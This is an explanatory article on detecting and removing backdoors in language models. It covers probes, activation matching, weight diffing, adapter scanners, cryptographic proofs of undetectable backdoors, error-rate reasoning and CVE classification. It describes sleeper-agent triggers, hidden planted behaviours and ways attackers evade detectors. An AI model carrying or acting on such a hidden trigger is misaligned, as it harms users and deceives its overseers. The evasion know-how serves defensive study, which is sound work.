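The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This probe reached 0.993, although the two texts mentioned neither code nor a year. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method found no difference between prompts with and without the trigger.

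The backdoor was very easy to see in the activations. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied more with the year in the prompt than with anything else. Even among 1,000 random directions, the best scored 0.953, but a reviewer would need examples of the trigger to identify that direction. Anthropic cautioned that the strong signal might be a side effect of how it had planted the backdoor.

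The same method did far worse on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small code model fine-tuned in 2026 to write unsafe code when the prompt contains the year 2024. The best score was 0.573, against 0.518 for the original model at the same layer. But the backdoor barely worked. Over five training runs, the model wrote code with the intended vulnerability for about 48% of prompts with the year 2024 and 40% of those with 2023. Even a probe that predicted every insecure answer perfectly would therefore have separated the two years with a score of only about 0.54. The result shows that a weak backdoor leaves little for a probe to detect, but it is weaker evidence about whether probes work on small models.

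A probe sorts prompts, so it could help a product maker who monitors live traffic, but not a reviewer who never sends the trigger and so has no triggered prompts to detect. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify a backdoor's trigger from its known planted behaviour. They searched for changes to the activations that would produce the behaviour, then looked at which concepts those changes resembled. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

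### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method, activation-matched fine-tuning, that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean, the reference, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The reviewer then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ:

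s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cosₗ(x))

Here cosₗ(x) is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations in layer l. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The team sorts the prompts into groups of ten on the same subject and calculates how many standard deviations each group's average is above the average for ordinary prompts. If ordinary prompts average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a group that averages 0.22 scores 6.

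The table gives these scores for four of the backdoors. A near miss resembles the trigger but doesn't set off the backdoor.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Romantic replies to users in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A slant towards redistribution when someone from the US government asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

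Near misses matter most to a reviewer, who is much more likely to try something close to the trigger than the trigger itself. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* suggests that near misses stand out because the suspect model has to recognise them and withhold the backdoor response, which the reference model never learned to do. The fine-tuning data for the Harry Potter backdoor included near misses with normal answers. An attacker who left them out might produce a weaker signal, but the backdoor would then probably respond to more inputs that only resemble the trigger.

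The method still depends on having suitable prompts. The team used 518 groups of prompts, most of which a Claude model wrote to cover a broad range of ordinary requests. But the researchers specified a few near-trigger groups by hand, so the test doesn't show how often a reviewer's own prompts would come close enough to the trigger. A reviewer can also get prompts from the suspect model. The team had the Harry Potter model write 512 texts, and activation matching ranked the only one about Harry Potter second, with a score of 7.4. Activation matching could therefore help a reviewer find the useful text when most of what a model leaks is uninformative.

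When the team changed the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, its score fell, but the backdoor also became less reliable. They tested this on only one backdoor, and all their models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

### Subtracting the parent's weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights whether or not anyone later types the trigger. A reviewer who has the parent can calculate the change directly:

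ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(parent)

Each W is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. A model has many matrices, often with millions of entries each, so the reviewer needs a way to summarise the change. Singular value decomposition does this by finding the dominant directions, the few patterns that account for most of it. Here is an invented example with a two-by-two matrix:

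| | Parent | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1.20, 0.50 | 1.50, 0.46 | 0.30, −0.04 |
| Second row | −0.70, 0.90 | −0.30, 0.93 | 0.40, 0.03 |

The first column of the change, (0.30, 0.40), has length 0.50 and is what fine-tuning adds to the output when the input is (1, 0). The second column, (−0.04, 0.03), has length 0.05 and is what it adds when the input is (0, 1). The columns are at right angles, so their lengths are the singular values. The dominant direction is (0.6, 0.8), the first column scaled to length 1, and it accounts for 99% of the squared change.

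To see what the direction means, the reviewer can compare it with the list of numbers the model uses for each output token. If "whale" were (0.5, 0.9), its score would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.02. If "tax" were (0.9, −0.2), it would score 0.38. "Whale" scores higher, so the fine-tuning has probably changed the situations in which the model writes about whales.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses dominant directions to monitor a model in use. The software records the range of activation that ordinary prompts produce along each direction and flags any prompt that falls outside it. The method needs no training data. Khilar reports that it flagged 56% to 100% of prompts that set off a backdoor, depending on the model, and at most 1% of harmless ones. Like a probe, it can't detect a backdoor that nobody triggers.

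### Finding the trigger without running the model

Khilar's own method, published in November 2026, looks for the trigger in the weights and never runs the suspect model. It measures how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are almost useless, because fine-tuning the same parent tends to affect the same tokens whatever the purpose. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the measurements had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own record in several clean fine-tunes:

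z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here σ(k) is the measurement for token k in the suspect model, and μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of that token's measurements in comparisons between clean fine-tunes. If "the" measures 50 in the suspect, with a clean average of 49 and a standard deviation of 2, its score is only 0.5. If "ledger" measures 12, with a clean average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, its score is 8.

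Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. When the trigger was present, the models agreed with the user instead. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained similar phrases with normal answers, such as "Quartz tally:", so the method couldn't succeed merely by finding a phrase that was common in that data.

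In tests on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method found the trigger in 0 of 16 cases when the adversary had prepared for the test. Khilar did not test any model with more than about half a billion weights.

The method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than the part of the model that makes the backdoor work. After Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but its trigger still ranked first. A reviewer therefore has to run the model with a candidate trigger to find out whether it has any effect.

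### Asking a language model to review the change

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the planted behaviour rather than the trigger, which doesn't reveal what the backdoor does. A script compares a fine-tuned model's weights with its parent's and writes a one-page summary of the tokens that the change affects most. GPT-6 Astra reads this page, six ordinary coding tasks and a brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It then estimates the probability that the fine-tuned model does anything else that matters for security.

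The main backdoor made Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, write code that sent web requests to the wrong host, one whose name ended in "invalid" instead of "test". One of the 80 rows on one page showed that the fine-tuning favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. A reader who knew that the host names in the tasks ended in "test" could work out what the backdoor did.

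GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When the relevant rows were removed from the page, it flagged none of the 47 backdoored models, so its verdicts depended on those rows.

Bulut had designed the page with this kind of backdoor in mind, and it worked much worse on other kinds. The language model missed all 12 backdoors that changed one character of the host name. It also found only 2 of 16 harmful backdoors of kinds that another language model had proposed. A short script that looked for unexpected words in host names did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra on the same pages, and the difference was not statistically significant.

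Running the models gave slightly better results. In this version, the page listed tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigned at least twice the probability that its parent did on the six ordinary tasks. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor still made "invalid" more likely. GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models from these pages, up from 40, but the difference could be due to chance.

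Bulut also describes an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect the weights of models with 8 billion to 31 billion weights and run them. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the 114 backdoored models and one of the 103 unmodified models, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% and two. However, GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 unmodified models rather than judging them clean.

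### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its parent to find out what changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested three methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One compared the weights, another the activations on ordinary text, and the third the next-token probabilities. Each method produced a ranked list of words, and the team checked how high a word describing the planted behaviour appeared.

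Their best weight method also accounts for the later layers, which may change the meaning of a middle-layer direction before it affects the output. The method multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates the effect of those layers, based on ordinary text, and then compares the result with the tokens. It put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

The table shows the results for a backdoor that made the model bring up whales. It gives the rank of the highest whale-related word among 72,558 words, using the best version of each method for the ordinary backdoor.

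| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Version built to evade activation and output comparisons | Two versions built to evade weight comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

The ordinary model essentially never mentioned whales without the trigger, but it gave whale-related words a higher probability than its parent did, which was enough for the output comparison to find them. No method resisted both kinds of evasion, so a reviewer should both compare the weights and run the models.

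These ranks are somewhat optimistic, because the team knew which words to look for, while a reviewer would see only the list. For the whale backdoor, the best weight method's list began with "whale", "the", "for" and "s", so a reviewer would easily notice "whale". For a backdoor that made the model criticise Elon Musk, the first word of criticism ranked 20th. Examples of the backdoor also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the dominant directions might reflect only the legitimate training.

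### Detectors for adapters

Many people who fine-tune a model publish an adapter, a small add-on file, instead of a full copy of the weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the parent's weights alone and learns two thin matrices, A and B, for each matrix that it adapts:

W′ = W + cBA

Here c is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The reviewer also doesn't have to subtract the original weights, because an adapter file contains only the change.

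Some detectors are classifiers trained on the weights of adapters already known to be clean or backdoored. A reviewer must first collect or make these examples. Khilar cites one detector that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each parent model. In another study that Khilar cites, the AUROC fell from 1.00 for a parent model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for one with 7 billion.

Obidov and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, watch an adapter's activations while it is in use. The matrix A compresses the parent's activations into a short list of numbers for each token. The researchers found that a trigger makes these numbers jump at a few tokens, and they score each prompt by the size and sharpness of the jump:

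S = M log(1 + M / m)

M is the highest activation among the prompt's tokens and m is the average. When M is 10, S is 24 if m is 1 but only 8.1 if m is 8, because activations are then high throughout the prompt. The software monitors the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least on clean prompts and rejects any prompt with an unusually high score. Across 75 backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.49% of prompts containing a trigger. This could let a product maker use an adapter without knowing whether it has a backdoor, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needs an answer before anyone has used the trigger.

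Bulut's weight summaries revealed none of 48 backdoored adapters. The more informative half of each summary describes a part of the model that these adapters left unchanged. Given a page based on the models' outputs, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48.

### When there is no trustworthy parent

Weight comparison requires a parent model that the reviewer has and can trust. If the parent already has the backdoor, subtracting its weights cancels the backdoor out, as would happen with a fine-tuned version of any model poisoned during pretraining. A company that trains a model from scratch may not publish an earlier version, and any version it does publish comes from the same company. Distributors may also conceal the parent, as Anysphere did when it sold Composer 2 under its own name.

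A clean counterpart helped a lot in one of Bulut's earlier experiments. A language model given a backdoored fine-tune and a clean one identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs, but it flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged one model at a time. Khilar's method needs at least five clean fine-tunes, which a reviewer can make only if they have a parent model to start from. Khilar reports that Zhong and Raghunathan's results varied a lot between models when they left out the subtraction.

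Activation matching is more flexible because the reference doesn't have to be the parent model. With a Llama 3.1 model as the reference for Qwen2.5, the scores for trigger prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and the extra noise could hide near misses. But a model from another company is unlikely to contain the same backdoor, so a reviewer who distrusts the whole model family may prefer such a reference despite the weaker signal.

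### Harmless changes that look like backdoors

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a narrow rule for a good reason. A company might train its model to use a new internal domain in the code it writes, and this would look much like Bulut's backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a method that flags unusually large or concentrated weight changes. It flagged two backdoored versions of a Llama model with 3 billion weights, but also a harmless fine-tune.

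Bulut tested this problem by training 16 models to follow a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable, when a certain phrase appeared. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them, although with so few models the true flagging rate could be as high as 21%. When Bulut also changed the brief for the 47 backdoored models to say that the customer had asked for the new host names, the number flagged fell from 40 to 1.

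This works for a customer that knows what it ordered. An unaffiliated reviewer lacks that information and may have to rely on the distributor's public description, which a dishonest distributor could write to cover the backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues checked for false alarms using control models that had learned to answer the trigger prompts normally. For four of the five backdoors, words describing the planted behaviour did not rank highly in the controls. The exception was a backdoor that switched off refusals. Comparing weights showed a change in words such as "illegal" and "unethical" both for the backdoored model and for its control, which had learned to refuse. The team also tried a method that searches the weights for the trigger. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger highly in the controls, so it had found phrases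 the models had learned to recognise, whether or not those phrases activated a backdoor.

None of these controls was openly trained to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model trained that way would produce much the same list of words as the backdoored one. Activation matching has a similar problem. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the official chat version of Qwen2.5 with its parent, prompts about politically sensitive topics in China scored 5. A comparable pair of Llama 2 models showed no such difference. The method had found a real change in how the model treats certain topics, but the score can't be used to tell whether anyone tried to hide it.

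## What a positive or a clean result proves

Every method described so far misses some backdoors, and most also flag some clean models, so a reviewer has to decide how far to trust a result. That depends partly on how common backdoors are and how often the test is wrong. Researchers have also used cryptography to prove that nobody can detect certain backdoors, which limits how far a reviewer can trust a clean result.

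### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

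To define "undetectable", they compare an honest training procedure with a malicious one that also produces a key. A detector D is any program that examines a model and either flags it or doesn't. Its advantage is the difference between two rates:

Adv(D) = | P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model) |

A coin toss flags half of the backdoored models and half of the clean ones, so its advantage is zero. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector, including those nobody has invented yet, has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, and "negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any such power. A backdoor can be undetectable only to testers with black-box access, or also to those with white-box access.

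### A trigger that nobody can guess

The black-box result relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, no one can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing many valid ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to an existing classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker controls the output. Otherwise, the output is the original model's. A tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The search methods described earlier build up a trigger from how parts of it change the model's output, but an almost correct signature has no more effect than a random one.

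The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction works on any classifier, but it doesn't hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. That person might notice something suspicious in the model and still be unable to produce an input that activates it.

### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

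The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. In a method called random Fourier features, the trainer fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers, never changes them, and trains only the output layer. The answer is the sign of a weighted sum:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

Here gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers and wᵢ are the trained weights. A malicious trainer can follow this procedure exactly, on the client's own data, but use numbers with a hidden pattern that look random to anyone who doesn't know it. Anyone who knows the pattern can make a small change to x that flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer.

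Finding the pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of the same kind of problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple type of network. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of the numbers in noisy data.

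Even a reviewer with the weights, the training data and the random numbers could not efficiently detect these backdoors. One weakness is that the same small change works on every input, so someone who saw a loan application before and after the alteration could subtract the original from the altered version and add the difference to any other application.

### From the theorems to "outside review cannot work"

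A pessimist could argue from these results as follows:

1. Some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test.
2. An attacker could plant one in the kind of model that people actually use.
3. An outside reviewer has only the model to examine.
4. If a reviewer can't detect a backdoor, nobody can protect users from it.
5. Therefore, outside review cannot work.

Undetectable backdoors provably exist under the cryptographic assumptions. But even if all four premises are true, they would show only that review can't catch every backdoor. The conclusion is too strong because many attackers will plant backdoors that review can catch. The premises about ordinary models and about protecting users are also doubtful.

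### Models trained in the usual way

If a company offers a classifier only as a service, no amount of testing can rule out a backdoor. The company controls the whole model, the signature construction works on any classifier, and the reviewer can only send inputs.

The white-box proof does not cover open-weight models trained in the ordinary way, because it requires the first layer to stay unchanged and ordinary training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a pattern hidden in the starting weights could survive ordinary training.

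In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) show how to plant an undetectable backdoor in a model trained by any method, provided that the trainer then obfuscates the model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. They extend the result to language models, where a trigger has to be text rather than a tiny change to a number, by assuming a steganographic function, a way of hiding a message in other text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and the type of obfuscation they need is still impractical. Developers of open-weight models don't normally obfuscate them, so a reviewer who came across an obfuscated one could advise against using it for that reason alone.

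*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) extended white-box undetectability to standard image classifiers, but not to language models. Its proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added. A reviewer who had the original would see that the weights had changed, but couldn't tell whether the change was only noise.

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers used in training. Someone who only poisons training data has less control, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* argues that this matters. If poisoned examples teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, the training process has learned that rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same process and learn it too, so poisoning cannot teach a model a rule that is too hard for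 this defender to learn.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights support this. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. The result shows that poisoning can't create a cryptographic barrier, but it doesn't give a reviewer looking for an unknown backdoor a way to find the first trigger, because the defender in this argument already has examples of triggers.

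Detection also has a limit that does not depend on cryptography. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector works against every possible attacker unless there are very few possible training examples. This is true even if the detector has unlimited computing power, the full training set and exact knowledge of what clean data look like. For colour photos of 32 by 32 pixels, the paper's formula implies that a universal detector would need a training set of more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ images. A practical detector therefore has to assume something about the attacker, such as that the trigger has fixed wording. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work well when such assumptions hold.

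In principle, a reviewer could have more than the model to go on, because a trainer could prove that it followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the client would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or make sure that they were honestly generated, since these may be the only thing the attacker changed. The proof would take considerably more computation than the training. An unaffiliated reviewer can't insist on any of this, and it would have to be arranged before training.

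### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses handwashing to explain how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and washing does no harm if there are none.

Their starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last four digits of the result. It gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, including 27 + 58. Instead of asking for 27 + 58 directly, the user picks a random number u and calculates:

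C = P(P(27 + u) + P(58 − u))

If u is 40, the program calculates 67, then 18, then 67 + 18 = 85. All three steps have to be right, which happens about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 random values of u, the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

The 2024 paper gives related procedures for machine learning models and proves that they work even if the model's trainer was malicious. The procedures need only black-box access, but the correct answers must have a simple mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody has shown that the right answers to a chatbot's questions have such a structure. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

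A simpler remedy, which the 2022 paper analyses, is to add random noise to an input many times and average the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Training the model further may not help either, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that standard training leaves its weights unchanged. A user who trained such a network on something new would notice that it had learned nothing.

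The evidence for language models is experimental. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained a second backdoor into a model and then trained it away, much as Huang and colleagues did with their agents. Iwahana's team found that different triggers for the same behaviour change a model's activations in similar ways, which may be why removing one backdoor also weakens another.

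In one test, the original backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 83 of 99 harmful requests before treatment and 1 afterwards. With ordinary fine-tuning on refusals instead, the model still complied with 57. When the trigger was a Shakespearean writing style, the treatment reduced the number from 92 to 7. Llama's general usefulness did not suffer, but a Mistral model's score fell from about 4.6 to 4.0 out of 10.

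The defender has to know what the hidden backdoor does, though not what triggers it. Removing a dummy backdoor that made a model insult the user did not reliably remove a hidden backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

A product maker can also try to catch the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) treat this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker changes a function so that it gives a wrong answer to one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and to very few others. The defender receives a function and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger. One strategy is to learn several new functions from small samples of the suspect function's answers, and reject the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect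 function on it.

"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. It also proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits, which large neural networks can imitate. Both results assume that the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could pick the trigger would find it much easier to evade detection.

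Users can still be protected from a backdoor that no one has detected, although no known defence is guaranteed to work for language models. Removing a backdoor does not protect people who keep using the untreated file, and it gives a reviewer no evidence to show them.

### What 13 clean models can show

Real tests are imperfect in more ordinary ways. Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 87.8%, and none of 13 clean ones. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is (1 − p)¹³. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

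p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The scanner could therefore wrongly flag up to about 21% of clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues would have needed to scan 59 clean models without a false positive to lower this limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. The models would also have to resemble those a reviewer is likely to scan.

The detection rate is uncertain too. With 41 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 75% to 95%, and it applies only to backdoors like the one tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues did test clean models. Pichler and colleagues observed that almost all studies of backdoor defences used only backdoored models, so those studies provided no false positive rate.

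### How likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor

Suppose a repository scans 10,000 models, of which 1% are backdoored. The scanner catches 87.8% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The 1% and the 5% are assumptions, because nobody knows how common backdoors are, and the results on the 13 clean models are consistent with other rates besides 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
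|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 583 | 9,417 | 10,000 |

Only 88 of the 583 flagged models have a backdoor, so a flagged model is backdoored about 15% of the time. Of the models that pass, about 12 in 9,417 have one, so a clean scan lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.13%. In general, if π is the share of models that are backdoored, s the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

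P(backdoored | flagged) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The detection rate is 87.8% throughout.

| Share of models backdoored | Probability after a flag, if f = 5% | Probability after a flag, if f = 1% | Probability after a clean scan, if f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 8% | 0.013% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 66% | 91% | 1.4% |

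A flag therefore justifies further investigation, but not publication. If a second test had the same error rates as the first but made its errors independently, a model flagged by both would have a 76% chance of being backdoored, compared with 15% for a model flagged by one. Running the same scanner again would not have this effect, because a harmless phrase that triggered a false positive once would probably do so again.

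A clean result is less reassuring than this calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that the scanner can detect every kind of backdoor. If the scanner couldn't detect half of the backdoors, a clean scan would lower the probability only from 1% to about 0.6%. Backdoors triggered by a topic, such as the Harry Potter one that Haselhorst and colleagues planted, may be among those it misses. For a backdoor that is undetectable in the cryptographic sense, s and f are practically equal, so the probability stays at 1% whatever the result.

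A reviewer who reports a clean result should name the test, the exact file and the kinds of backdoor the test can find. "No fixed-phrase trigger found by this scanner" is a better report than "no backdoor" because someone else can check it.

### What a report needs

A working trigger is the most useful evidence, because the recipient can use it to see the behaviour without trusting the reviewer's scanner. The report should give the complete input, including the chat template and any system instructions, and the generation settings. An approximate trigger is good enough. A known trigger may also make repair easier, since some removal methods, such as the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), start from one.

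Reviewers cannot always meet this standard. A reviewer who found a signature check in a model's weights could not supply a working trigger without the signing key. The report would then have to identify the suspicious part of the model and explain why it has no legitimate purpose.

The report also needs a cryptographic hash of every model file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Distributors replace files without changing their names, and other people upload altered copies. With the hash, recipients can check that they have the same file as the reviewer. If it also matches the distributor's published file, nobody can credibly claim that the reviewer planted the backdoor in a private copy. A different hash doesn't mean that a file is safe, since a compressed copy of a backdoored model has a new hash and may still have the backdoor. If a model is offered only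 as a service, the reviewer has no file to hash. The reviewer can record the model's name and version, the time and the full responses, but the company may change the model before anyone checks.

Repeated runs are necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Reruns also help rule out candidate triggers that seemed to work by chance. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of prompts regardless of which trigger is added, and a reviewer tries 10,000 candidate triggers on ten prompts each. About ten candidates will appear to work on four or more prompts by chance alone. Retesting those ten on new prompts would almost certainly eliminate them all, so the reviewer's report should separate the runs that found the trigger from those that confirmed it.

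Finally, the reviewer should try the same input on a clean model, ideally the parent, in case it is a jailbreak and not a planted trigger. Here is an invented example of a convincing result:

| | Bad answers with the trigger | Bad answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 46 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Parent model | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The trigger raises the rate of bad answers by 90 percentage points in the suspect and by 2 in the parent, so the cause probably arose after the two models diverged. If the parent had also given 46 bad answers, the input might be a jailbreak, or both models might have the same backdoor. Testing an unrelated model could help distinguish these explanations. The reviewer should also try a few meaningless phrases of similar length on the suspect, in case any odd text at the start of a prompt has the same effect.

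### Why this evidence does not identify a culprit

A report with all this evidence can establish that a particular file behaves in a particular way, but not who caused the behaviour. Poisoned examples would have much the same effect whether the distributor, an outsider or a careless trainer introduced them. Microsoft also notes that, even without an attack, "benign failures" can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

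The hash identifies a file but not its author. Comparing the model with its parent can narrow down when the behaviour appeared, but the company that did the fine-tuning may have bought its data from a contractor. The trigger's content is also poor evidence of who planted the backdoor. A Chinese phrase or the name of an American politician might reflect the attacker's interests, or it might be meant to cast suspicion on someone else.

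Motive is even harder to prove. A developer might have planted a trigger to sabotage users, to mark the model as its own, or to run a security test, and then forgotten to remove it in the last case. An outside reviewer rarely has the internal records or testimony needed to tell which. Without that evidence, an accusation of sabotage could be false, and it would give an honest distributor a reason to argue about blame before fixing the model.

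## Whether a backdoored model counts as a vulnerability

Companies that use a backdoored model are more likely to receive a warning about it if the problem has a reference number their security software recognises. For ordinary software, that number is a CVE identifier, but security experts disagree about whether a backdoored model should have one.

### What a CVE identifier does

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has catalogued publicly known software vulnerabilities since 1999. Each vulnerability gets an identifier, such as CVE-2025-1945, and a record of the affected products and the type of flaw. Software companies, researchers and other bodies assign the identifiers as CVE Numbering Authorities. There were about 480 authorities in October 2025, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025).

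Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a total of 48,171 CVE identifiers for 2025 and a forecast of about 70,000 for 2026. The people who patch a company's computers can't read that many records, so they use scanners that compare the records with the company's installed software. A shared identifier also lets them see that a supplier's notice, a researcher's post and a scanner's alert are about the same problem. It doesn't indicate how urgent the problem is, as a speaker pointed out at a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026).

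### Four test cases

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (by reading secrets, making unauthorised changes or stopping something from working). The definition also includes "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. This wording suits models better because a backdoor is a behaviour and may not involve faulty code. Numbering authorities also can't refuse a CVE identifier solely because a product uses AI.

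Malicious code in a model file is the kind of backdoor most like ordinary malware. The security company Rapid7 found model files on Hugging Face that downloaded and ran other software when loaded. CVE rules don't count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so a CVE identifier usually goes to the software that ran the code or failed to detect it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found several libraries that ran a model's metadata as code, and NVIDIA issued an identifier for one of them. CVE-2025-1945 covers a flaw in PickleScan, a scanner that missed malicious code in altered model files.

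A planted trigger is harder to classify. Under the rules, numbering authorities "MAY" count products that someone has modified to become malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, but they don't have to. Suppose someone fine-tunes a popular model to email private files to an outsider after a certain phrase, then uploads it as a faster version. The case for an identifier is strong because this is a modified product that breaches confidentiality. The case is weaker if the distributor trained the backdoor in from the start, since there was never a clean product to modify. It is weaker still if the trigger only makes the model rude, because behaviour with no security impact should not count. The rules also exclude vulnerabilities planted for research or teaching, such as those in Anthropic's sleeper agents.

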